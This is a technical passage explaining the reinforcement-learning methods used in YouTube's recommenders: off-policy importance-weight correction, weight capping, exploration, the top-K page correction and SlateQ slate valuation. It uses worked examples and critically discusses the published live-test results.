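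| Learner without correction | 4.5 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Learner with correction, in the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The uncorrected learner improves the average reward from 4.0 to 5.5, but it recommends the best item as often as the worst. Item 10 earns ten times the reward of item 1, but the old policy showed it a tenth as often, so the two effects cancel.

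The correction multiplies each logged example by the importance weight π(*a*)/β(*a*). The average over the log then becomes

$$\sum_a \beta(a)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\beta(a)}\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

which is the true gradient, because β cancels. If the learner starts by giving every item 10%, the weight is 5.5 for item 10 and 0.55 for item 1, so one logged showing of item 10 counts as much as ten showings of item 1 before the rewards come in. As training goes on, the policy moves nearly all its probability to item 10, and the average reward approaches 10.

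As Gupta and colleagues state, the correction requires common support, meaning that the old policy must give some probability to everything the new policy might choose. If the old policy had never picked item 10, the log would hold no examples of it to reweight. Chen and colleagues' claim that the corrected learner finds the best policy however the data came about is therefore too strong. Common support is easy to arrange with ten items, but with millions of videos and a different state for every viewer, most combinations never occur.

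### The weight for a whole evening

A single ratio is enough when each recommendation stands alone. When recommendations follow one another, the new policy would also have led viewers into different states beforehand and shown them different videos afterward. The full weight has to account for both:

$$\omega(s_t,a_t) = \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s_t)}{d^{\beta}_t(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t'=t+1}^{|\tau|} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

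The ratio of the *d* terms compares how often viewers reach state $s_t$ under the new policy and under the old ones. The middle ratio is the one from the ten-item example, and the product covers every later recommendation in the sequence τ.

Products of many ratios are extremely unstable. Suppose the old recommender chose between two kinds of video with equal probability, and the new one picks one kind 80% of the time. Each ratio is then 1.6 or 0.4, and its average square is 1.36. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of examples by the average squared weight to estimate the equivalent number of unweighted examples. With one ratio per session, 10,000 logged sessions are equivalent to about 7,350 unweighted sessions. With ten ratios multiplied together, they are equivalent to about 460, and with twenty, about 21.

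Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the middle ratio:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over logged recommendations. They call this a first-order approximation, and they acknowledge that it biases the gradient slightly in exchange for much less noise. The correction covers which video the recommender chose at that moment. But $R_t$ is still the return that followed when the old recommenders chose all the later videos.

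The tennis example shows how this can mislead. The highlights reel earns 12 minutes. The lesson earns a return of 33.2, but only if the recommender follows it with the two videos the viewer would go on to watch. Suppose the old recommenders did so on one visit in ten, and on the other nine the viewer left after the lesson's 8 minutes. The average logged return for the lesson is then 0.1 × 33.2 + 0.9 × 8, or about 10.5, so with the one-ratio correction the reel looks better. A new policy that always chose the right follow-ups would earn 33.2 from the lesson. The full weight would give the correct estimate, because it assigns the good visits a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of zero.

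So the approximation estimates which video is best to recommend now, assuming the old recommenders will choose the ones after it. Continuous retraining reduces this problem because once the new policy starts choosing better follow-ups, they appear in later logs and raise the lesson's return. But the REINFORCE generator supplied only some of YouTube's candidates, so the logs never reflected its choices alone.

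Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Achiam and colleagues that the approximation can change total reward by at most an amount proportional to the average gap between the two policies' probabilities. This guarantee is strong when the new policy resembles the old one and weakens as the two diverge. But elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues reject a family of methods that allow only small policy changes, because they say YouTube's catalogue and audience shift too fast for small changes to be enough.

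### Estimating what the old recommenders would have done

Calculating the weight requires β, which the log did not record, partly because Chen and colleagues did not control many of the recommenders. In addition, some recommenders always showed their top choice, so the logged probability would have been 1 for whatever they showed and 0 for everything else, which is of very little use to a learner.

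The researchers estimated β from the log instead. They added a second softmax output, or head, to the network and trained it to predict which video the old recommenders had recommended. This β head used the same viewer state as the policy head but had its own parameters. The policy head was trained only on videos that earned a reward, weighted by return. The β head was trained on every recommended video, clicked or not, without reward weights. Leaving out the ignored videos would have distorted its estimate of what the old recommenders recommended.

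Sharing the state risks training the network to predict old recommendations at the expense of finding good new ones. To prevent this, the engineers blocked the β head's gradient from reaching the recurrent network, so its errors adjusted only the head's own parameters. They also tried two fully separate networks, which took more computing without improving the results.

The estimate turns fixed rules into probabilities by pooling them. If one recommender always shows A to viewers in a certain state, another always shows B, and each handles half of the visits, the β head learns a probability of 50% for each item. Chen and colleagues took the idea from Strehl and colleagues, who argued that a rule that picks A one week and B the next can count as random over the two weeks. Strehl and colleagues used one overall frequency per item, whereas YouTube's estimate also depended on the viewer's state.

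Pooling is safe only when the reason for switching from A to B is unrelated to how much people would watch. If a recommender showed A on workdays and B on holidays, B would get credit for viewing caused by the extra free time, unless the state recorded the date. The network received the time, the device and the type of page as inputs, which removes some of these confusions. Errors in β matter most for rare videos. If the true probability is one in a thousand and the estimate is one in ten thousand, the weight is ten times too large.

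### What the correction changed on YouTube

For the live test, Chen and colleagues trained two models on data from YouTube's full traffic. The control model weighted its examples by reward alone, while the test model also used the importance weight. Nearly all of the test model's data came from the control model, which is the situation the importance weight is meant to correct for.

To compare the two models, the researchers ranked videos by how often the control model nominated them. The share of nominations from outside the top ranks was nearly three times as high in the test group. This result fits the ten-item simulation well. The correction moved the generator away from videos it would have nominated simply because its predecessor had.

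The effect on viewers is less clear. Time spent watching, which the researchers called ViewTime, showed no statistically significant change. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which they took as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more. It could also mean that people were sampling more videos and finishing fewer, or that the newly nominated videos were shorter. If total time did stay level, time per video fell by about half a percent. YouTube stopped using views as its goal in 2012 because it considered them a poor measure of satisfaction, and the same objection applies to this increase in views.

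The result may have been muted partly because a separate model ranked the generator's videos before viewers saw any. Tripling the share of less-nominated videos in one generator's output would not necessarily triple their share on the page, and the paper does not report how many of them viewers were shown.

### Capping the weights

The importance weight is largest when the new policy gives a high probability to a video that the old recommenders almost never showed. The correction is designed for these examples, but they are also the least reliable because so few viewers saw them. Suppose the old recommenders gave a video a probability of 0.01% and the new policy gives it 1%, for a weight of 100. If the only viewer who saw it fell asleep and left YouTube playing for three hours, training weights that session as if it had happened 100 times.

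Chen and colleagues limited the damage by capping the weight at a constant *c*:

$$\bar\omega_c(s,a) = \min\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},\; c\right)$$

In production the cap *c* was *e*³, or about 20. The researchers compared the production model, which by then also extended the correction to whole pages of videos, with one that had a cap of *e*⁵, or about 148. ViewTime fell by 0.52% with the looser cap, even though that cap brings the gradient closer to the mathematically correct one. The researchers suspect that the model with the looser cap overfitted to a few logged videos that had earned high rewards by chance.

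The cap can also hold back the best item if the old policy rarely chose it, as the ten-item example shows. The old policy chose item 10 once in 55 times, so the item's weight approaches 55 as the new policy moves toward it. A cap of *e*³ would stop the weight at about 20. Under the capped gradient, the learner ends up choosing item 10 about 41% of the time and item 9 about 59%, for an average reward of 9.4. A cap of *e*⁵ is too high to affect this example, so the learner would reach an average reward of 10. On YouTube, where rewards are noisy and the true β is unknown, the tighter cap still did better.

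The researchers tried two other ways to control the weights. One divides each weight by the total for its batch of examples, and the other penalizes the new policy for diverging from the old one. Neither improved the live metrics more than capping had.

Gupta and colleagues studied ways to reduce the noise without adding bias. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because the constant's effects cancel out across all the videos. A well-chosen baseline makes the individual estimates vary less. Gupta and colleagues derived the best baseline for single decisions, and their method learned faster in simulations of a recommender. Adopting it at YouTube would have required the policy to learn from ignored videos as well, because a baseline changes their score from zero to a negative number. Chen and colleagues had left those videos out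 partly to save computation.

### Exploration without random videos

Weighting can't correct for videos that never appear in the log, so the recommender has to try some videos it would otherwise pass over. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks an item at random a small fraction of the time. Chen and colleagues ruled it out because a random video from YouTube's catalogue might be inappropriate and would probably be a bad recommendation. Learning this way would also be slow, since the catalogue has millions of videos and the viewer would never want nearly all of those picked at random.

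The REINFORCE system used Boltzmann exploration, which draws videos according to the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely ones. Videos with higher scores appear more often, and those with very low scores almost never appear. The temperature *T* controls how random the draw is. For three videos with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top video's probability from 67% to 87%, and raising it to 2 cuts that probability to 51%.

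Calculating these probabilities for millions of videos on every visit would take too long. The system therefore retrieves the *M* best-matching videos, where *M* is much larger than the *K* it needs, and calculates probabilities only for those. It fills some of the *K* places with the top matches and draws the rest at random from the other retrieved videos. This keeps very poor matches away from viewers, but it also means that the system never explores beyond the best *M* and may never show a video that the model badly underrates.

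In the first live test, YouTube served the partly random recommendations to a small group of viewers and did not change the training. At a temperature of 1, ViewTime did not change significantly, which suggests that the randomness did viewers no measurable harm. The test could not show any benefit, because the benefit comes from training on the data that the randomness produces.

In the follow-up experiment, with groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, one of two models learned partly from randomized pages. That model raised ViewTime by 0.07%, a statistically significant difference of about four seconds a day at 2025's average viewing. Only 5% of users had supplied the exploratory data, and the researchers expected a larger gain once everyone did. YouTube then launched the random policy in full. It did so before testing the importance weight, so when that correction went live, the log already held a wider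 range of videos than a purely top-ranked system would have produced.

Each successful change became part of the production system and the baseline for the next test, so Chen and colleagues warn against comparing later experiments with the earlier system. Rawat further concludes that their published gains are over the immediately preceding model. The 2019 paper does not report how the REINFORCE generator compared with the supervised one before it.

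### Later corrections

Three years later, some of the same researchers returned to the missing part of the weight in *Off-Policy Actor Critic for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They write that the REINFORCE system had significantly outperformed a sophisticated supervised one in production, but that its one-ratio shortcut led to policies that were not the best for the team's long-term goal.

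Their remedy was a second network, the critic, which estimates the return *Q*(*s*, *a*) that would follow a recommendation if the new policy made all the later choices. It learns by temporal differences, meaning that it adjusts each estimate toward the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

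In the tennis example, the critic can learn from the one good visit in ten that the right follow-up is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. If the new policy always chooses that follow-up, the lesson's value becomes 8 + 0.9 × 28 = 33.2. The bad visits no longer lower the estimate, and the calculation doesn't need a long product of ratios. Chen, Xu and colleagues report that the system beat their baseline offline and improved viewers' long-term experience in live tests.

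The critic learns partly from its own estimates, which brings back some of the instability that had led the team to avoid Q-learning. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) calls the stability of such actor-critic methods unsatisfactory, because the policy and the value estimates keep changing in response to each other.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also found that recommenders with a softmax policy can be too pessimistic about actions missing from the log. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the usual problem is that learners overrate actions they have no data on. The pessimism is likely because whenever a logged video earns a reward and its probability rises, the softmax lowers the probabilities of all the others, including those nobody has tried.

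Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) keep REINFORCE and restore some of the missing ratios. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, they multiply the ratio for the current recommendation by those for the next several. They trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions, with a reward of 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played.

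They could not test the recommender on live listeners, so they estimated the return per session from the log and a model of listeners' reactions. Without any correction, the estimate was 0.613, slightly below the 0.618 of a plain classifier trained on tracks that people liked or finished. Correcting with one ratio, as YouTube did, raised it to 0.625. Five ratios gave 0.629, ten gave 0.631, and fifteen gave 0.630. Most of the benefit therefore came from the single ratio that YouTube had kept. The differences are small, and the researchers give no error bars. Another of their estimators, which uses only importance weights, put the new policy's return at 1.47, although the logged sessions averaged only 0.59. They consider a live test the necessary next step.

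Matveev and colleagues also capped their weights at 0.5, far lower than YouTube's cap. At that cap, a track that the new policy is much more likely to choose than the old one counts no more than a track it is half as likely to choose. The correction can reduce the influence of tracks that the new policy has abandoned, but it can hardly boost tracks that the old policy neglected, which was its purpose at YouTube. The system also leaves out the ratios for earlier steps in the session, so it does not account for how the new policy would change the states that listeners reach.

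None of these methods deals with the ranker. Suppose the generator puts a documentary on half of its shortlists, and the ranker then shows it to the viewer one time in ten. The viewer sees it on 5% of visits. If the old system also showed it 5% of the time, the correct weight is 1, but a calculation based on the generator alone gives 0.5/0.05, or 10. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) describes a method by Ma and colleagues that uses the probability of a video getting through both stages:

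$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{A} p(A \mid s)\, q(a \mid A, s)$$

where *p* is the probability that the generator produces shortlist *A*, and *q* is the probability that the ranker picks video *a* from it. Training then updates the generator and leaves the ranker fixed.

Even with the right formula, the old log may not contain enough data to judge a new combination of generator and ranker. The method in *CASP* (2026) for choosing among candidate systems is based on both the estimated value of each one and a separate assessment of whether the logged data can support that estimate.

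## Correcting for a page of videos: the top-K method

The off-policy correction moves the policy toward recommending the single video with the highest expected return. That would suit the music recommender of Matveev and colleagues, which plays one track at a time. But a YouTube homepage shows many videos, so finding only the best one does little to help fill the page.

Suppose a viewer wants tennis on 50% of visits and jazz on 45%. They watch 20 minutes of whichever they came for, and leave if they can't find it. A tennis video then yields an expected 10 minutes of watching, and a jazz video 9. A page with room for only one video should always show tennis. With room for two, it should show one of each, which yields 19 minutes on average, because a second tennis video would add almost nothing. But a policy that gives tennis a probability near 100% leaves jazz, which is nearly as good, with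 a probability near zero, just like videos this viewer would never watch.

The most direct remedy, treating every possible page as a separate action and learning which brings the highest reward, is impractical because there are too many pages. A catalogue of one million videos contains about 5 × 10⁸² different sets of 16, and YouTube's is larger. A system can still learn from whole pages without listing them all. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that builds a page one item at a time and learns from a second model's estimate of the complete page's reward. Its designers argue that shoppers' reactions to a page cannot be split into independent signals for each product. Chen and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that viewers' reactions to a page can be split into independent signals for each video.

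### Two assumptions about the viewer

Chen and colleagues assume that a viewer interacts with at most one video on the page, so the whole return belongs to that video. They also assume that a video's expected return does not depend on the other videos shown. The value of a page *A* is then the sum of the values of its videos:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,A)] = \sum_{a \in A} r(s,a)$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from showing video *a*, allowing for the chance that the viewer ignores it. The page with one tennis and one jazz video fits both assumptions, because the viewer wants one or the other, and the jazz video doesn't make tennis less appealing when the viewer wants tennis.

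People often watch one video from a homepage and come back for another, and Chen and colleagues note that viewers may interact with several. Ie and colleagues make the same single-choice assumption for another YouTube recommender, arguing that people can watch only one video at a time. If a viewer returns to the page for a second video, their system logs a new event, with the viewer in a new state. This works well if the page refreshes in between. Otherwise, the recommender chose the second video before the first one had changed what the viewer wanted.

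The independence assumption is harder to defend, because it makes the formula overvalue pages of similar videos. If two tennis videos are worth 10 minutes each on their own, the formula gives a page with both a value of 20 minutes, more than the 19 for a page with tennis and jazz. But a viewer who wants tennis will watch only one of the two, so the page is actually worth about 10 minutes.

In a footnote, Chen and colleagues say the assumption holds if the viewer and the later stages of the system inspect each video independently. Four months before the REINFORCE paper's presentation, YouTube engineers had described a later stage that does not inspect videos independently. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) presented a method for re-ranking recommendations so that pages contain fewer near-duplicates.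 Sagar Jain and Ed Chi co-wrote both papers. Wilhelm and colleagues report substantial short- and long-term increases in engagement, which would be hard to explain if each video's return were independent of its neighbors.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes YouTube's later work on this problem, a final homepage stage that fills the places from the top down. At each step, it assumes that the viewer has rejected everything placed so far. After a yoga video, for example, it lowers the estimated chance that the viewer wants yoga, so the next place is more likely to go to something else. In a live test, this raised the number of daily users by 0.05%. Stronger settings made viewing more varied but the recommendations less relevant, and the gain in daily users peaked at an intermediate setting. The method drops the independence assumption but still assumes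 that viewers watch at most one video per page.

Adding videos can also make people less likely to choose any of them. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said the company used to believe in showing as many videos as possible, but its experiments suggested that some viewers find the choice overwhelming and pick nothing, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views*. A desktop homepage with fewer videos increased engagement with long-form ones. Beaupré gave no figures, and the redesign also enlarged the thumbnails, so the gain may not have come from having fewer choices.

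### The chance of appearing on the page

To turn the two assumptions into a training rule, Chen and colleagues imagine building a page by drawing *K* videos independently from the policy π and removing duplicates. One draw misses video *a* with probability 1 − π(*a*|*s*), and all *K* draws miss it with that probability raised to the power *K*. The chance that the video appears at least once is therefore

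$$\alpha(a \mid s) = 1 - \big(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\big)^K$$

Since the value of a page is the sum of the values of its videos, the policy's average return is $\sum_a \alpha(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$. This is the single-video objective with α in place of π, and the same substitution works in the corrected gradient. For one logged video, leaving out the return, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\nabla \log \alpha \;=\; \frac{\nabla \alpha}{\beta} \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \pi}\,\nabla \pi \;=\; \frac{\pi}{\beta}\,\lambda_K\,\nabla \log \pi$$

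with

$$\lambda_K = \frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \pi} = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

The engineers could keep their existing training method and multiply each example by λ. When *K* is 1, λ is also 1, and the rule reduces to the ordinary correction. When *K* is 16, the value YouTube used, the formulas give:

| Policy's probability π | Chance of appearing α | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
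| 4.2% | 50% | 8.4 |
| 17% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

If a video with a 1% probability earns a reward, training now raises its score almost 14 times as strongly as before. At 20%, the update shrinks to about half its former size, because the video would already appear on 97% of pages and a higher probability would gain little. At 50%, rewards for that video have almost no effect on the policy. The ordinary correction would keep pushing the best video toward 100%, at the expense of the others. With λ, the push stops once the video is almost sure to appear, which leaves probability for other good videos.

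The multiplier also amplifies noise in rewards for rare videos. As Chen and colleagues define it, the cap on importance weights limits π/β to about 20 but does not limit λ, so the combined weight on a rare video can reach about 320.

In practice, the generator didn't draw its candidates independently, so α only approximates a video's chance of being nominated. *K* controls how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is not the number of videos on the homepage, because the ranker made the final selection.

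### Two good items out of ten

Chen and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with ten items and two places to fill. One item had a reward of 10, another had 9, and the other eight had 1 each. The log came from the old recommender, which had shown all ten equally often.

With the ordinary correction, the policy gave nearly all its probability to the best item. It still ranked the second-best item above the other eight, but all nine had probabilities close to zero. With the top-K correction and *K* set to 2, the second-best item kept a substantial share of the probability.

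The formula gives the ideal split. If the best item has probability *p* and the second-best has 1 − *p*, the balance point is where a little more probability would add the same reward for either:

$$10 \times 2(1-p) = 9 \times 2p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac{10}{19} \approx 53\%$$

The second-best item gets the other 47%. At this split, extra probability adds about 9.5 units of reward for either of the top two items but only 2 for any of the others, so the others get none. Chen and colleagues plot their result without printing the numbers. Rawat reads the plot as roughly 60% and 40%, possibly because training stopped before reaching the exact optimum.

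Two draws from the ordinary policy almost always produce the best item twice. Once the duplicate is removed, the page has one item and a reward of 10. Two draws from the 53–47 policy produce an average reward of about 14.3. This is below the maximum of 19 because the two draws pick the same item about half the time.

The advantage depends partly on how the system fills the page. If it took the two most likely items, both policies would reach 19, since the ordinary one also ranks the top two correctly. The simulation leaves out a problem with real catalogues, where the system estimates the scores of millions of videos from noisy data and the order of videos with probabilities near zero is much less reliable. It also adds the two items' rewards, which assumes they are independent, although on a real page they are not.

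### Live results

On YouTube, the engineers compared a top-K model with the previous production model, which used the ordinary correction. With *K* set to 16, ViewTime rose by 0.85% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, so time per video rose by about 1%.

After the new model went into production with a *K* of 16, the engineers tried other values in a five-day experiment. Setting *K* to 1, which restores the ordinary correction, lowered ViewTime by 0.66% compared with the production model. Setting it to 2 lowered ViewTime by 0.35%, and 32 did about as well as 16. In a follow-up experiment, a *K* of 8 raised ViewTime by 0.15% over the production setting, a statistically significant gain.

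Most of the gain disappeared when the engineers removed the correction by setting *K* = 1, which is good evidence that the first result was not due to chance. The loss was smaller than the 0.84% fall that would have fully reversed the 0.85% increase. This may be due to noise or to the training data, which by then came largely from the top-K model. The results for 8, 16 and 32 suggest that the exact value matters little once the policy spreads its probability over more than a few videos.

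It is less clear whether viewers saw better-balanced pages. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to a better "full-page experience", but as Rawat points out, they report no measure of diversity for this test. They also don't report how much the two models' nominations overlapped. The top-K model may have given the ranker a more useful range of candidates, as the theory predicts, and it may also have found more long videos that the ranker scored highly.

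### From minutes to satisfaction

Chen and colleagues say their live experiments show that these methods improve users' long-term satisfaction. But they report only ViewTime and the number of videos viewed, not survey answers or whether people came back more often in later weeks.

The researchers also interpret the two measures inconsistently. When the ordinary correction raised the number of videos viewed and left ViewTime about the same, they took the extra views as a sign of more enjoyment. When the top-K correction raised ViewTime and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed, they took the extra minutes as a sign of a better experience. Either interpretation could be right, but a reader can't tell what result would have counted as a fall in satisfaction. Each result might have counted against the correction if the researchers had judged it by the measure they favored for the other.

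When YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, it hoped viewers would spend more time on fewer videos. The top-K model may have helped more viewers find what they wanted right away, but a small shift toward longer videos would look the same in the data. If the average view lasts 10 minutes, replacing one 5-minute view in every hundred with a 15-minute view raises time per video by 1%. The viewer might prefer the longer video, or might get the same information from it more slowly.

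Both models also learned from rewards for user activity. The test therefore shows that the top-K model was better at producing behavior close to what the engineers had trained it to produce. It does not independently test whether that behavior reflects satisfaction. A YouTube information sheet lists watch time under "Engagement", which is a more accurate name for what ViewTime measures.

The engineers could have asked a sample of viewers in both groups whether their time had been well spent, or compared how many viewers returned the following month, to tell whether the page was better or just kept people watching longer. YouTube later included some of this evidence in its tests. Wang and colleagues, who include Minmin Chen and Ed Chi from the REINFORCE paper, judged their homepage method by the number of daily users and by "overall user enjoyment", a measure that combines time spent with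 survey answers, checks on content quality and other factors. The enjoyment measure rose by 0.09%, but YouTube has not published the formula, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from time spent.

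## SlateQ: estimating the long-term value of a slate

In June 2019, four months after Chen and colleagues presented the REINFORCE system, Ie and colleagues described SlateQ, a second reinforcement-learning method that Google had tested on YouTube. SlateQ works in the ranker. For each video on the shortlist, it estimates the total reward that will follow if the viewer clicks, then combines these estimates into a value for the whole slate.

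Ie and colleagues call this total "long-term value" (LTV), and by "value" they mean engagement, such as time spent watching. They argue in a footnote that engagement reflects some form of user satisfaction, but they present no survey answers to support this. One of the colleagues is Jim McFadden, the engineer who had worried that people felt their nightly hours on YouTube were a waste.

### One value per video

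In the live system, the ranker chose from about a thousand candidates. There are roughly 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of them, even ignoring order. Ordinary Q-learning, applied to slates, would estimate a separate value *Q*(*s*, *A*) for showing each slate *A* to a viewer in state *s*. It could only ever try a tiny fraction of the slates, and what it learned about one would not automatically carry over to another with nine of the same ten videos. It would also have to find the best slate within tens of milliseconds, while the viewer waited.

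Ie and colleagues avoid this with two assumptions. First, they assume that the viewer chooses at most one video from a slate, as in the REINFORCE paper, and they add a "null item" to every slate to represent choosing nothing. Second, they assume that the reward and the viewer's next state depend only on the chosen video. For example, how long someone watches a tennis lesson, and what they want next, must not depend on the videos they passed over.

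This second assumption is weaker than the one behind the top-K correction, which treats a video's expected return from being on the page, including its chance of a click, as independent of its neighbors. In SlateQ, the chance of a click can depend on the neighbors, and only what follows the click is assumed to be independent of them. Ie and colleagues concede that a thumbnail can arouse curiosity even if nobody clicks on it, but argue that the assumption may still be a reasonable simplification, especially where unclicked videos affect viewers much less than watched ones.

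The LTV of video *i*, once the viewer has clicked on it, is

$$\bar Q(s,i) = R(s,i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,i)\, V(s')$$

where *R* is the immediate reward, *P*(*s*′|*s*, *i*) is the probability that watching *i* leaves the viewer in state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of everything that follows from there. The value of a slate has the same form, with *A* in place of *i*. Under the two assumptions, the slate's reward and its next-state probabilities are averages over the videos the viewer might choose. Substituting those averages and collecting the terms for each video gives

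$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\, \bar Q(s,i)$$

The system now needs one value per video instead of one per slate. The only part that depends on the combination of videos is *P*(*i*|*s*, *A*), the chance that the viewer picks *i* from this slate. Ie and colleagues calculate it with a choice model from economics:

$$P(i \mid s,A) = \frac{v(s,i)}{v(s,\bot) + \sum_{j \in A} v(s,j)}$$

Here *v* is a video's appeal and ⊥ is the null item. YouTube's ranker already predicted click rates, which could serve as the measure of appeal.

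Suppose a page has room for two videos and the null item has a weight of 1. The candidates are:

| Video | Appeal | Immediate value | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The formulas give these values for the three possible slates:

| Slate | Chance of no click | Immediate value | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17% | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| A and C | 14% | 7.3 | 8.1 |
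| B and C | 17% | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With A and B on the page, the weights add up to 6, so the viewer picks A half the time, B a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. The slate's LTV is half of 10 plus a third of 18, or 11. A myopic ranker would show A and C, while SlateQ would show A and B, giving up 1.3 units of immediate value for 2.9 more in the long run. SlateQ includes B, which has the least appeal and the lowest immediate value, because of what people watch afterward.

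### The weak point of the choice model

The choice formula handles near-duplicates badly. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2026) explains why with a restaurant example. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want Italian or Chinese food and then picks a restaurant of that kind at random. If there are ten Italian restaurants and two Chinese ones, the diner goes to each Italian restaurant 5% of the time and each Chinese one 25% of the time. To fit those figures, the formula has to give each Chinese restaurant five times the appeal of each Italian one. It therefore ranks both Chinese restaurants above all the Italian ones, although the diner has no preference between the cuisines.

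On a homepage, a second tennis video takes clicks mainly from the first. But under the formula, it takes them from every other video in proportion to their appeal, so pairing tennis with jazz adds no extra value. SlateQ can therefore undervalue a varied page.

Krause and Oosterhuis propose a mixed logit model, which averages the choice formula over the different tastes a viewer might have on a given visit. Ie and colleagues mention this model but use the simpler one. In tests on synthetic and real data, the mixed model produced more relevant and more varied slates than the methods Krause and Oosterhuis compared it with, but they did not test it on live users.

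Giovanidis (2022), in *SlateFree*, objects to relying on a choice model. SlateQ requires a model of how viewers choose, and must learn one separately if none is available, which he says doubles the learning effort. His method instead learns the value of having each video on the slate directly from what viewers do, and it outperformed SlateQ in his numerical tests. The objection is weaker for YouTube, where engineers already maintained a click model. It matters more where that model is wrong, because errors in the predicted choices lead to errors in the slate's estimated value.

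### Learning from consecutive visits

The live system learned with SARSA, a method named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The engineers took pairs of consecutive homepage visits from the log. On the first visit, the viewer clicked on video *i*, which earned a reward *r*. On the second, the viewer was in state *s*′ and the recommender showed slate *A*′. The update is

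$$\bar Q(s,i) \leftarrow \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\,\bar Q(s',j)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

where α, the learning rate, controls how far one example moves the estimate.

Suppose the current estimate for B is 18, and a viewer clicks on it and watches for 6 minutes. The next page has one video with a 50% chance of a click and an LTV of 10, and another with a 30% chance and an LTV of 20, so the page is worth 11. With γ at 0.9, B's value in this example is 6 + 0.9 × 11, or 15.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls from 18 to about 17.8. The update uses the predicted chance of each click on the next page instead of the viewer's actual click, which makes the estimates less noisy.

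A neural network produces the estimates, and training moves its output toward the new figure. The estimates for the second page come from an older copy of the network that the engineers update periodically. Otherwise, every adjustment to the network would also change the target it was learning to match.

SARSA uses the second page that the existing recommender chose, so it estimates B's value if YouTube keeps recommending as it does now. Picking the best slate according to these values improves on the existing policy by one step. Engineers can then serve viewers with the improved policy, train on the new data, and improve the policy again.

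Q-learning tries to learn the value of the best possible policy directly, by assuming that the recommender will choose the best slate next time:

$$\bar Q(s,i) \leftarrow \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{A'} \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\,\bar Q(s',j)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

This requires a search for the best slate for every training example. SARSA needs that search only when a viewer opens the page.

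### Finding the best slate

With a value for every video, the ranker still has to choose *k* of them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if video *i* is on the slate and 0 if not. The slate's value is then a fraction:

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i\, v_i\, \bar Q_i}{v_\bot + \sum_i x_i\, v_i}$$

Ie and colleagues turn the problem of maximizing this fraction into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. They first let each $x_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, which does no harm because some best solution still consists of whole videos. Then they define *t* as 1 divided by the denominator, and $y_i$ as $x_i t$. The problem becomes

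$$\max \sum_i y_i\, v_i\, \bar Q_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t\,v_\bot + \sum_i y_i\, v_i = 1, \quad \sum_i y_i \le kt, \quad 0 \le y_i \le t$$

The published program leaves out the constraint $y_i \le t$, which stops a video from filling more than one place in the slate. Without this constraint, the best solution in the example above would be two copies of B, with a value of 14.4.

Two shortcuts are faster. The top-k method multiplies each video's appeal by its LTV and picks the videos with the highest scores. In the example, the scores are 30 for A, 36 for B and 27 for C, so top-k finds the right slate. The greedy method fills one place at a time and recalculates the slate's value with each remaining video.

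Both shortcuts can pick a worse slate when an appealing video draws clicks away from better ones. Ie and colleagues give the example of a video with an appeal of 2 and an LTV of 0.8, and two others that each have an appeal of 1 and an LTV of 1. Both shortcuts pick the first video and one of the others, for a slate value of 0.65. A slate of the two videos with an LTV of 1 would be worth 0.67. The loss here is small, but they also show that the top-k method has no guaranteed minimum performance relative to the best slate.

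### Simulated viewers

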